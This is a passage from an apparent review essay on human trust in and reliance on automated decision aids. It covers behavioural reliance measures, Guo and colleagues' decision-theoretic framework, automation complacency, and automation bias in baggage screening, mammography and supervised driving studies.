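How an aid presents its advice can also matter more than its reliability. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had students search images of subway passengers' baggage for items such as knives and guns, which appeared in 30% of the images. The aid was 70, 80 or 90% reliable. Zhou assigned six students to each level and told them which one they had. Each student used both a binary alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and a graded alarm, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain judgements.

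At 90% reliability, the aid alone had a *d*′ of 2.56. Students with the binary alarm did about 11% better than that. With the graded alarm, the same students reached 1.87, well below the aid alone. They knew the aid was 90% reliable both times, so their knowledge of its average accuracy can't explain the difference.

Zhou suggests that extra grades carry little information when an aid is nearly always right, and may confuse people. The first claim doesn't fit the study's own settings. Out of every 100 images, the 90% aid gave an uncertain message on 16, and those 16 contained six of its ten errors. The messages were a good guide to when the aid might be wrong, but a student who believed "Warning" would have been misled in four cases out of seven.

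With six people per group, the result needs repeating before it is used to redesign alarms. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but explains only one exclusion, of a student whose accuracy fell below the aid's. Since Zhou was testing whether people with an aid do worse than the aid alone, removing someone for doing worse would make the teams look better than they were.

### When average calibration is enough

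Knowing an aid's average reliability is enough if the user has to accept or refuse the aid as a whole, much as Muir's operators chose between automatic and manual control. A hospital that can buy only one of two diagnostic programs can't choose between them case by case, so even a rough estimate of each program's reliability is enough if it ranks the better one higher.

Average calibration is also enough when the user has no other information about each case. Li and Steyvers found that a person who performs at chance should always defer to the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters, not the sensitivity of its confidence. For example, a guard who hears the alarm but can't see the X-ray image can't tell right alarms from wrong ones, so nobody could fairly blame him for missing the aid's errors.

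The exact figure matters more to the guard if some errors are worse than others. Suppose missing a weapon is as bad as opening 100 bags. He should then open any bag with more than a 1% chance of holding a weapon. In the earlier example with 50 weapons among 1,000 bags, about 32% of marked bags and 0.6% of unmarked bags held a weapon, so he should open only the marked ones. If he overestimated the aid's misses and thought 2% of unmarked bags held weapons, he would open all 860 of them to find five weapons, even though missing five is only as bad as opening 500 bags. Good calibration prevents this mistake, provided he knows the figures for marked and unmarked bags separately.

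A user who can see the image may still gain little accuracy by looking at it. When the screener who is 80% accurate alone combines the 93% accurate aid's yes-or-no answers with her own impression in the best way, she is only 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the aid alone. A manager who cared only about the number of correct decisions could reasonably tell her to follow the aid every time. That instruction would defeat the purpose if he had hired her to catch the aid's mistakes, because she would never overrule it.

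## Do behavioural measures of reliance predict performance better?

Researchers can score what people do with an aid's advice instead of giving them a trust questionnaire. Some of these scores are certain to predict performance, but only because researchers calculate both from the same right and wrong answers.

Suppose a screener judges 100 bags. For each one she gives her own answer, sees the aid's, and then gives a final answer. Her first answers are right for 70 bags, the aid's for 80, and her final answers for 82.

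| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

The main behavioural scores all come from these counts.

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the advice / all cases | 88/100 = 88% |
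| Switch rate | changes to the aid's answer / cases where the first answer and the advice differ | 28/40 = 70% |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice | 13/20 = 65% |
| Under-reliance rate | right advice rejected / all right advice | 5/80 = 6% |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers corrected / wrong first answers that met right advice | 20/25 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept / right first answers that met wrong advice | 7/15 = 47% |

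The agreement rate overstates her reliance because it includes 60 bags for which she had chosen the aid's answer before seeing it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions that researchers can't infer reliance from such cases, and the switch rate excludes them.

Ahn and colleagues used the weight of advice for probability estimates, but in a yes-or-no task it gives no more information than the switch rate. The measure divides the change in her answer by the gap between her first answer and the advice. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the result is 1 when she switches and 0 when she doesn't. The average over the 40 disagreements is therefore 0.70, the same as her switch rate.

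Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the last two scores in the table as a pair. Later studies have used them, including *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), in which people judged whether reviews were genuine. Having two scores helps because someone who follows all advice gets 100% for relative AI reliance but zero for relative self-reliance.

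The two measures still leave out some of the aid's errors. The screener missed 13 of them, eight because she dropped her own correct answer for the aid's wrong one and five because she had already made the same mistake. Relative self-reliance includes only the eight, even though nobody questioned the other five.

Relative self-reliance can also depend on very few cases. Over 20 trials, a 90% reliable aid makes two errors. A person who is right 80% of the time alone will usually have answered one or both of those trials correctly at first, so her relative self-reliance can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

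### Appropriate reliance is accuracy under another name

In a yes-or-no task, the final answer is either the aid's answer or its opposite. Accepting right advice therefore always gives a right answer, and so does rejecting wrong advice. If *r* is the aid's reliability, *A* the share of right advice a person accepts and *J* the share of wrong advice she rejects, then

accuracy = *rA* + (1 − *r*)*J*.

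The screener accepts 75 of 80 right recommendations and rejects 7 of 20 wrong ones, so her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 82%. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so the share of cases in which she relies appropriately must also be 82%.

If appropriate reliance and accuracy are scored from the same yes-or-no cases, they are the same measure. A researcher who finds that well-calibrated users score higher on both might report two benefits of calibration when she has found only one. The earlier illustration of how weak links multiply assumed a correlation of 0.5 between appropriate reliance and performance. Here that correlation is exactly 1, so the only unknown is how strongly calibration is related to accuracy.

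*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, describes three views of appropriate reliance, each with its own labels. When right advice leads someone to correct a wrong first answer, the outcome is called "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", depending on the view. One view applies the label "appropriate reliance" to every outcome with a right final answer, including those where the advice was wrong. The review also notes that there is limited research on consensus about these views and on their validity in different domains.

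Appropriate reliance and accuracy can differ in other tasks. On a question with four possible answers, a person may correctly reject the aid's choice and then pick another wrong one. If she accepts all 80 right recommendations and rejects all 20 wrong ones, but finds the right answer after only half of those rejections, her reliance is perfect and her accuracy is 90%. Performance measures may also include speed, or give a missed weapon more weight than a false alarm.

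Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are also ingredients of accuracy. As long as the screener keeps every answer that the aid agrees with, her accuracy is

0.55 + 0.25 × (relative AI reliance) + 0.15 × (relative self-reliance).

The three numbers are the shares of bags on which both she and the aid were right at first, only the aid was right, and only she was right. With this aid, a one-point rise in relative AI reliance improves accuracy more than a one-point rise in relative self-reliance. She could therefore improve her accuracy just by following more of the aid's advice, both right and wrong, without getting better at spotting its errors.

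That seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which some people saw explanations with the AI's advice. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The researchers warn against taking the improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

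The separate scores can show this kind of change. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case, and to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with intervals from about 0 to 33% for the increase and from 1 to 25% for the decrease. Still, we would expect this pattern if examples mostly make people more willing to follow advice.

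A behavioural score could give independent evidence if researchers used it to predict an outcome that wasn't used to calculate it. For example, they could calculate a person's relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance from half of the trials, then check how well these predict her accuracy on the other half. A strong result would show that she uses advice consistently, but not that calibrated trust is the reason.

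### The right rate on the wrong cases

An overall reliance rate has the opposite fault, because it leaves out whether the accepted advice was right. This is why users B and C in the 200-case example could accept almost the same share of advice but differ so much in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the extremes for an AI system that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. Her accuracy is 100% if she rejects only wrong recommendations and 33.3% if she rejects only right ones.

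Wischnewski and colleagues describe a vehicle-spotting experiment in which Jensen, Khan and Albayram based the ideal level of reliance on performance instead of simply matching it to the aid's reliability. People with the less reliable aid tended to hand over too many images, while those with the more reliable aid tended to hand over too few.

This score suits the decision participants faced, because they chose only how many images to hand over before each round. It would be less suitable if they could also choose which ones. Suppose the ideal is 14 images, and two people each hand over that many. One gives the aid clear images, which it judges well, and keeps the blurry ones. The other does the reverse. Both match the ideal, but the aid will make more mistakes for the second person.

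The ideal number of images to hand over also depends on the payment rule. If the experimenters gave more credit for speed, handing over more images would become the best choice, and someone who had been over-trusting might now count as under-trusting even if her opinion of the automation stayed the same. Because the ideal is defined as the number that gives the best expected performance, people who depart from it for any reason should do worse on average.

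### Separating the rate from the choice of cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calculates separately how much performance people lose by relying at the wrong rate and by relying in the wrong cases. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The screener's reliance level is her switch rate, 70%.

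They then compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees both recommendations and the case itself, and always picks the recommendation more likely to be right. To work out what this decision-maker would do, we need to know when the aid does better than the screener. Suppose some bags are tidy and others cluttered, and the 40 disagreements divide as follows.

| | Disagreements | Aid right | Screener's first answer right |
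|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy bags | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| Cluttered bags | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. The **rational baseline** is the best score available by always following the same judge. The aid alone gets 80% and the screener alone 70%, so the baseline is 80%.
2. The **rational benchmark** is the best score available by choosing between them case by case. The rational decision-maker follows the aid on tidy bags and the screener on cluttered ones. She gets 21 + 12 = 33 disagreements right, plus the 55 bags on which both were right, for a score of 88%. Her reliance level is 24/40, or 60%, which Guo and colleagues call the appropriate level.
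3. The **mis-reliant rational benchmark** is the best score available at the screener's actual reliance level. To switch 28 times, the rational decision-maker has to follow the aid on all 24 tidy bags and on four cluttered ones. The aid is right about 21 of the tidy bags and, on average, one of the four cluttered ones. The screener is right about nine of the remaining 12. The score is 55 + 21 + 1 + 9 = 86%.
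4. The **behavioural performance** is what the screener actually scored, 82%.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which here is 8 points. The *reliance loss* is (88 − 86)/8, or 25%. The *discrimination loss* is (86 − 82)/8, or 50%. The remaining 25% is her improvement over the aid alone. She loses twice as much by following the aid on the wrong bags as by following it slightly too often.

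Measuring how many points a person loses by departing from the ideal reliance rate matters because the same departure can lower the score a lot or not at all. If the person and the aid were equally likely to be right in every disagreement, any reliance rate would give the same expected score. A measure based only on distance from the ideal rate would still count any departure from it as an error.

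The framework also resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in earlier research. Suppose a second screener gives the same first answers but switches to the aid's answer in a random 60% of disagreements. She scores 76%, which is worse than the aid alone, so she seems to have relied on it too little. But 14 of her 24 errors come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. In Guo and colleagues' terms, she relies on the aid at exactly the appropriate level, and all her loss comes from poor discrimination.

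I think "appropriate level" is a misleading name, though. A 60% rate is best for someone who knows which bags to judge herself. The second screener doesn't know this, and each extra percentage point of switching adds a tenth of a point to her accuracy, so her best rate is 100%, which would raise her accuracy to 80%. If a manager told the first screener to rely on the aid less because she was above the appropriate level, she might reject more correct advice and do worse. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that steps to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

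### What the reanalysis found

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments, starting with one by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Almost all the groups did worse than the AI alone, but even a perfectly rational decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' judgement. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

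It did find that people performed better when told how accurate the AI was than when shown a heatmap explanation. The group told the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss but a similar reliance loss, although one might expect an overall accuracy figure to calibrate trust by helping people rely on the AI at the right rate.

This is surprising because an average is the same for every review, so it doesn't show which recommendations are wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that people learned something from it about how the AI's answers relate to the truth, which they didn't learn from the heatmaps. Perhaps people also compared it with their own confidence, keeping their own answer when they felt sure and following the AI when they didn't, which would improve discrimination.

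In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve their results. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on the AI more than the rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Discrimination loss accounted for most of the gap between their performance and the benchmark.

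For people like these, even perfectly calibrated overall trust might bring little improvement. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations to help people tell when the AI will probably succeed and when it will probably fail.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others first made their own. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Switch rates and the scores proposed by Schemmer and colleagues all require a first answer, so collecting them may change the reliance that researchers are trying to measure.

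The share of the loss attributed to poor discrimination also depends on how researchers estimate the benchmark. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treated the experimental data as a complete description of the possible cases. When every case is unique, this means the rational decision-maker in effect knows who is right each time. For the first screener, this would raise the benchmark from 88 to 95%, because at least one of the two judges was right about 95 bags. Her discrimination loss would rise from 50 to 67% without any change in her behaviour. No real screener could reach that benchmark. Guo and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped, which gives a lower benchmark. Their conclusions held.

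The framework assumes that people choose between their own recommendation and the AI's, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people can settle on a value between the two. It also doesn't show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves, since either mistake can lead them to follow the wrong recommendation.

### Does it matter if behaviour doesn't reveal trust?

None of these scores shows why a person followed the aid. If Jensen's participants handed over extra images only to save effort, it would be inaccurate to call that over-trust.

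Some studies find a stronger correlation between what people report and what they do than the average of 0.15 that Patton calculated. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. But they were asked about reliance, which is closer to the behaviour than trust is, and their answers still explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed the recommendations. People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more.

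The practical reply is that an airport needs its screeners to find weapons, and their attitudes to the aid matter only if they affect detection. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluations consider objective performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

I find this convincing when the aim is to judge how well a person and an aid work together. A manager can count the weapons that screeners miss without knowing why they accept wrong advice, but he has to know why to reduce that number. Telling screeners how often the aid is wrong may help those who think too highly of it, but it won't help those who already know and accept its advice because they have only 20 seconds for each bag.

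## What makes people notice an aid's errors?

Suppose a baggage-screening aid gives no alarm for a bag with a knife in it. To catch the mistake, the screener has to look at the image herself and be able to recognise the knife. She also has to expect that the aid may miss something, and have time to stop the bag.

A trust score could reflect two of these four requirements. People who trust an aid may look less carefully at the evidence, and a belief about the aid's reliability is an expectation about how often it will fail. But a researcher can learn almost nothing from a trust score about the screener's skill or how many seconds she gets for each bag.

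The requirements also limit one another. Suppose the screener properly examines 70% of the armed bags that her aid misses, recognises the weapon in 60% of those, and stops 90% of the ones she recognises. She catches 38% of the aid's misses. If better-calibrated trust led her to examine 90% of these bags, she would catch 49%. A novice who recognises only 20% of the weapons she looks at would go from 13% to 16% with the same change in behaviour. (Expectation has no number of its own here because it works through the others, by changing how often she looks and how readily she believes what she sees.)

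### Complacency and where people look

When people monitor automation poorly because it nearly always works, researchers call this complacency. In a much-cited 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. Neville Moray later objected that missed failures alone don't prove complacency, because someone who checks the automation as often as she should will still miss some. To show that people are complacent, researchers have to measure how often they check.

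*Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) therefore repeated the experiment with an eye tracker and trust ratings. The 24 participants spent two hours in a flight simulator, steering with a joystick, managing fuel and watching four engine gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge showed an abnormal value, which the automation usually corrected. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to step in. If she missed the failure, the gauge reset itself and nobody told her.

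For one group, the automation consistently corrected 87.5% of the faults, leaving two failures in each ten-minute block. For another, it consistently corrected 56%, leaving seven. For the other two groups, it alternated between these rates.

The group with constantly reliable automation caught the smallest share of failures and went longest between looks at the gauges. The alternating automation failed just as rarely in its reliable blocks, but the people using it caught significantly more of those failures, so the rarity of failures can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps they had learned from the unreliable blocks to expect failures.

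Bagheri and Jamieson still hesitated to call the first group complacent, because complacency should deepen with time. This group went longer between looks only for the first half hour, and then the gaps shrank towards everyone else's. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups either, but with six people in each, the study would probably have missed a real difference.

Participants who gave higher trust ratings tended to catch a smaller share of failures (r = −0.39). They also tended to leave longer gaps between looks (r = 0.34), and people who left longer gaps tended to catch fewer failures (r = −0.57). Multiplying the last two correlations gives −0.19, so less frequent looking could account for about half of the −0.39 correlation between trust and detection.

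However, some of the link probably exists because poor monitoring raises trust, rather than the reverse. A participant who missed both failures in a block would believe that the automation had corrected all 16 faults, so she would have good reason to rate it highly.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that attention plays a central role. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Too much trust alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it should also make people complacent when they only have to watch the automation. If the attention account is right, a supervisor could improve monitoring by removing the manual tasks, without changing anyone's opinion of the automation.

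### Why people miss rare failures they know about

A person who knows exactly how often an aid fails has a good reason not to watch it closely. In the flight simulator, each failure lasted ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch about half of them. To catch them all, she would have to glance every ten seconds, or 30 more times per block. Each extra glance would take her attention away from steering and fuel, and together they would catch one more failure with the more reliable automation, compared with three or four more with the less reliable automation.

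Calibration therefore doesn't guarantee good monitoring, and may even make it worse. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. As the system's reliability increased, trust rose, so the trust ratings would have passed a comparative test of calibration, but monitoring got worse. Monitoring also declined as people gained experience with the system, and it was worse when the displays were mentally demanding to check.

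People can also know that something might happen without being ready for it when it does. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 studies in which pilots in realistic cockpit simulators met an unexpected event, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light. Every pilot knows that such things can happen, but the pilots missed 48% of events that were the first surprise of the experiment and 29% of those that came after an earlier one. Most of these events weren't errors by a decision aid.

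After an earlier surprise, the share of events outside the window that pilots missed fell from 50% to 23%, but the share missed inside the cockpit stayed at 41%. Part of the drop may have another cause, because many studies of first surprises outside the window used a cockpit display that drew pilots' eyes downwards. These figures give little support to the idea that one memorable failure makes people more watchful in general.

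### When an aid gets worse without warning

A user's knowledge of the failure rate can also go out of date. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far an aid's reliability has to fall before people report it. The paper reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches. In training, the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without announcement. Participants checked each of its answers and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had become less reliable.

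After 60 screens, a typical participant had a 50% chance of having reported a decline if an aid that started at 90% had lost about 7.1 points. After 100 screens, a loss of 4.6 points was enough. For an aid that started at 75%, the corresponding losses were 6.4 and 2.5 points. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people more likely to dismiss early errors as chance.

That may be true, but people with the 75% aid were also more likely to press the button when nothing had changed. According to the fitted model, when there was no decline, a typical participant would still report one in 31% of scenarios with the 75% aid and 9% with the 90% aid. With a drop of five points, the figures were 68% and 55%. The lower threshold for the worse aid therefore partly reflects a greater willingness to report a decline.

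It's also unclear whether the participants were slow. If errors occur at random, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes about 10 errors in 100 screens, and one that is right 85% of the time makes about 15, but chance can easily shift either count by three or four. Someone who counted every error and knew the best cut-off would tell these two aids apart only about 78% of the time. The typical participant scored about 73%, the average of the 55% of real drops they reported and the 91% of unchanged aids they correctly didn't report. A user who notices a small decline late may be paying attention but have too little evidence to detect it sooner.

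But participants differed widely in how readily they reported a drop. With a five-point drop from 90%, someone one standard deviation less ready to report than average would have pressed the button by the end of 16% of scenarios, and someone one standard deviation more ready than average would have done so in 89%. Tan and colleagues analysed only button presses, not trust ratings, so we don't know whether the participants who were more reluctant to report also trusted the aid more.

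### The skill to judge the evidence

Unaided skill was a plausible moderator in the study by Merritt and colleagues. Medical studies provide some evidence that unaided skill matters, because they often compare readers with different amounts of experience.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested them only with correct suggestions wouldn't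 have found out which readers could correct wrong ones.

In a smaller study of brain scans, experience fully protected readers from being misled by an AI system's false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 cases with and without the system's marks. In cases where the system wrongly marked a healthy blood vessel, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. They still made mistakes, since they called the other 11 readings suspicious to some degree even without the AI.

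Trust ratings may not reveal this skill. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students. Half of the participants had an aid that was 75% reliable. The screeners were better at detecting guns and knives, but the two groups trusted the aid equally.

The screeners also followed the aid more often than the students did, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that the screeners used it to confirm what they had already decided. Another reason may be that the aid never missed a weapon, so its "no target" message was always correct. A skilled screener would often agree with that message simply because she could see that the bag was harmless.

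### When the aid says nothing

Experience protects users less when the aid's error is an omission. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish incorrect advice from missing advice. A user can check incorrect advice, but when advice is missing, she has to find the problem herself, with nothing to suggest that there is one.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a British study of mammograms, tested both kinds of error. Ten readers from the national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, first judged 60 cases alone. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked.

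Working alone, the median reader caught 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, or about ten. With the AI, the median fell to 39%, or five to six. But the median reader did better with the AI on healthy cases that it falsely marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% alone.

Surprisingly, a false alarm can make people more likely to say that a woman is healthy. In one case described in AuntMinnie's report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on a normal mammogram when working alone, but only two did so with the AI, even though the AI had placed three marks on the images. Those marks had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and readers may have found the low scores reassuring.

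Both results would also follow if readers had become less willing to recall women for further tests in the second round, because they would then miss more cancers and clear more healthy cases. The AI may not be the only reason for such a shift, since everyone worked alone first and with the AI second. Readers' results on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help show whether they had become less willing to recall women in general or only where the AI had made no mark.

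In the eye-tracking data, readers appeared to search slightly less when the AI missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second compared with 0.47 when working alone. Over 25 seconds, that is about 11 fixations instead of 12. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues think this reduced search led to undetected lesions. One fewer fixation seems too small a change to explain the loss of almost half the detections, unless the missing fixation would usually have landed on the cancer. Readers may also have seen the lesion and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

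Taib and colleagues mention no measure of trust in their abstract, and it's hard to say what calibrated trust would have been. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in ordinary screening, because the researchers had chosen the cases to include more errors. A reader whose trust matched the AI's performance in her clinic would have trusted it too much in the experiment.

Steering attention this way can help when the marks are right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested radiologists on 75 mammograms with cancer and 75 without. AI support made them more accurate overall and drew their gaze towards suspicious areas. A hospital can't easily keep this benefit and avoid the harm, because a reader who looks more at marked areas has less time for the rest of the image.

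### When the alarm points to the wrong place

An aid can also flag a dangerous bag for the wrong reason. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 99 of the 112 professional screeners they recruited at an international airport. The screeners searched realistic X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives. Their aid screened only for explosives and drew a red frame around anything suspicious. It marked 75% of the bombs and gave false alarms on about 7% of the other bags, for an overall reliability of 91%.

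The three groups had equally reliable aids that made errors on different bags. In one group, all 32 false alarms were on harmless bags. In another, all were miscues, the researchers' term for false alarms on bags with a gun or knife outside the red frame. In the third, half were of each kind. Everyone knew how often the aid was right and that miscues could occur, and had 66 practice images with feedback.

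Screeners' miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher in both groups with miscues. The increase was smaller for guns, which are easier to see. In the group with only miscues, half of the 32 knife images had a miscue. If all the extra misses were on those images, the miss rate there rose by about 16 points. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may lead people to stop searching once they have dealt with the marked object.

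Average trust ratings were almost identical in the three groups, at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. The aids also had the same overall reliability, so a researcher comparing trust with reliability would have found no difference in calibration. Yet only one of the two kinds of error led people to miss knives.

The screeners recognised most of the miscues. They rarely accepted the marked object as a bomb, and were least likely to do so when all of the false alarms were miscues. They would score well on a measure of appropriate reliance because they rejected wrong advice. But a screener who correctly judges the marked object harmless and then passes the bag has let a knife through. If she had believed the aid and sent the bag for a manual search, a colleague would probably have found the knife. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend that screeners send every bag with an alarm to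 a second inspection, while still searching all the images themselves.

That recommendation also addresses the shortage of time. Screeners had 15 seconds per image, the limit at many airports, and dismissing a false alarm takes some of that time. In the mammogram study, which had no such limit, AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

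### Looking straight at the problem

More information about how an aid works can make its errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Both groups saw the same predictions, but one also saw how the model worked, meaning how much each feature of an apartment added to the price.

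People who could see how a simple model worked were better at working out what it would predict, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as a small one with too many bathrooms. The researchers think the extra numbers overloaded them, which may have kept them from asking whether the apartment made sense.

The main measure related to trust in these experiments was behavioural, the gap between the model's price and the person's final estimate. On average, people followed the transparent model no more closely, but that average wouldn't have shown that they followed it too closely on the apartments where it was most wrong.

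Even full attention to the right place may not be enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), people supervised a highly reliable self-driving car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road, which the automation would not avoid. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, but 21 of the 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the obstacle.

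These drivers had met the first requirement and had the skill to recognise a car in the road. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers did not understand that they needed to act. They had seen their own car handle everything for half an hour and seem to have expected it to handle this too. A researcher who measured monitoring only by where people looked would have rated them as good supervisors.

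### Evidence that less trust helps

Several studies have found that people who trust automation less catch more of its failures. Bagheri and Jamieson found a correlation of −0.39, which would explain about 15% of the variance in detection, compared with the 4% that Merritt and colleagues found for calibration. In Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, which contains a pair of studies very similar to Bailey and Scerbo's, people who reported more trust in automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it were worse at monitoring overall. In the face-matching study by Carragher and colleagues, people who distrusted the system beforehand were better at correcting its errors. Because their trust was measured before the session, this result can't be due to people trusting the system more after failing to notice its errors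 in the session.

A general tendency to inattention could produce the same pattern. In a study of 40 students described by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, those who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation were worse at spotting its failures. But they were also worse at a tracking task done entirely by hand, where trust in automation could hardly have made a difference. Their complacency scores correlated with scores on questionnaires about everyday mental lapses (0.71) and boredom (0.60), so some of them may just have been easily distracted.

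A later analysis, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), divided the 76 test-track drivers by whether they reported high or low trust that the automation would avoid the obstacle. Drivers with high trust generally reacted later or not at all, and they were the only ones who crashed.

Unlike most others, this measure of trust is about one object at one moment, so it's not surprising that it did much better than general ratings. But the drivers didn't know about the obstacle until it appeared, so they could only have reported this trust afterwards. A driver who has just hit a stationary car without braking might say "I trusted the car to stop" simply to explain the crash.

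All of these studies link detection to lower trust, not to better-matched trust. A driver who distrusted every automated car, including those that would have steered around the obstacle, would have done just as well on the test track. The closest evidence for better-matched trust is still the modest link Merritt and colleagues found.

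## Does improving calibration improve performance?

People with accurate beliefs about an aid may perform better because of those beliefs, or they may have learned about the aid by performing well. To find out which, researchers can randomly assign some people to conditions that should improve their calibration, then compare the groups' performance.

Researchers have tried to improve calibration by showing how confident an aid is in each answer, warning people who seem to rely on it too much, displaying its reasoning and explaining its limitations. Some of these experiments concern the calibration of the aid's own confidence rather than of the user's trust. An aid's confidence is calibrated if, for instance, it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Users may still trust such an aid far too much or too little.

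### When calibration improved and performance didn't

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 crowdworkers predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. After each prediction, they chose whether to submit their own answer or an AI system's. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

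Without this information, participants relied on the AI about equally often regardless of its confidence. When they had it, they relied on the AI much more when its confidence was above 80%. Their reliance was better calibrated case by case, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

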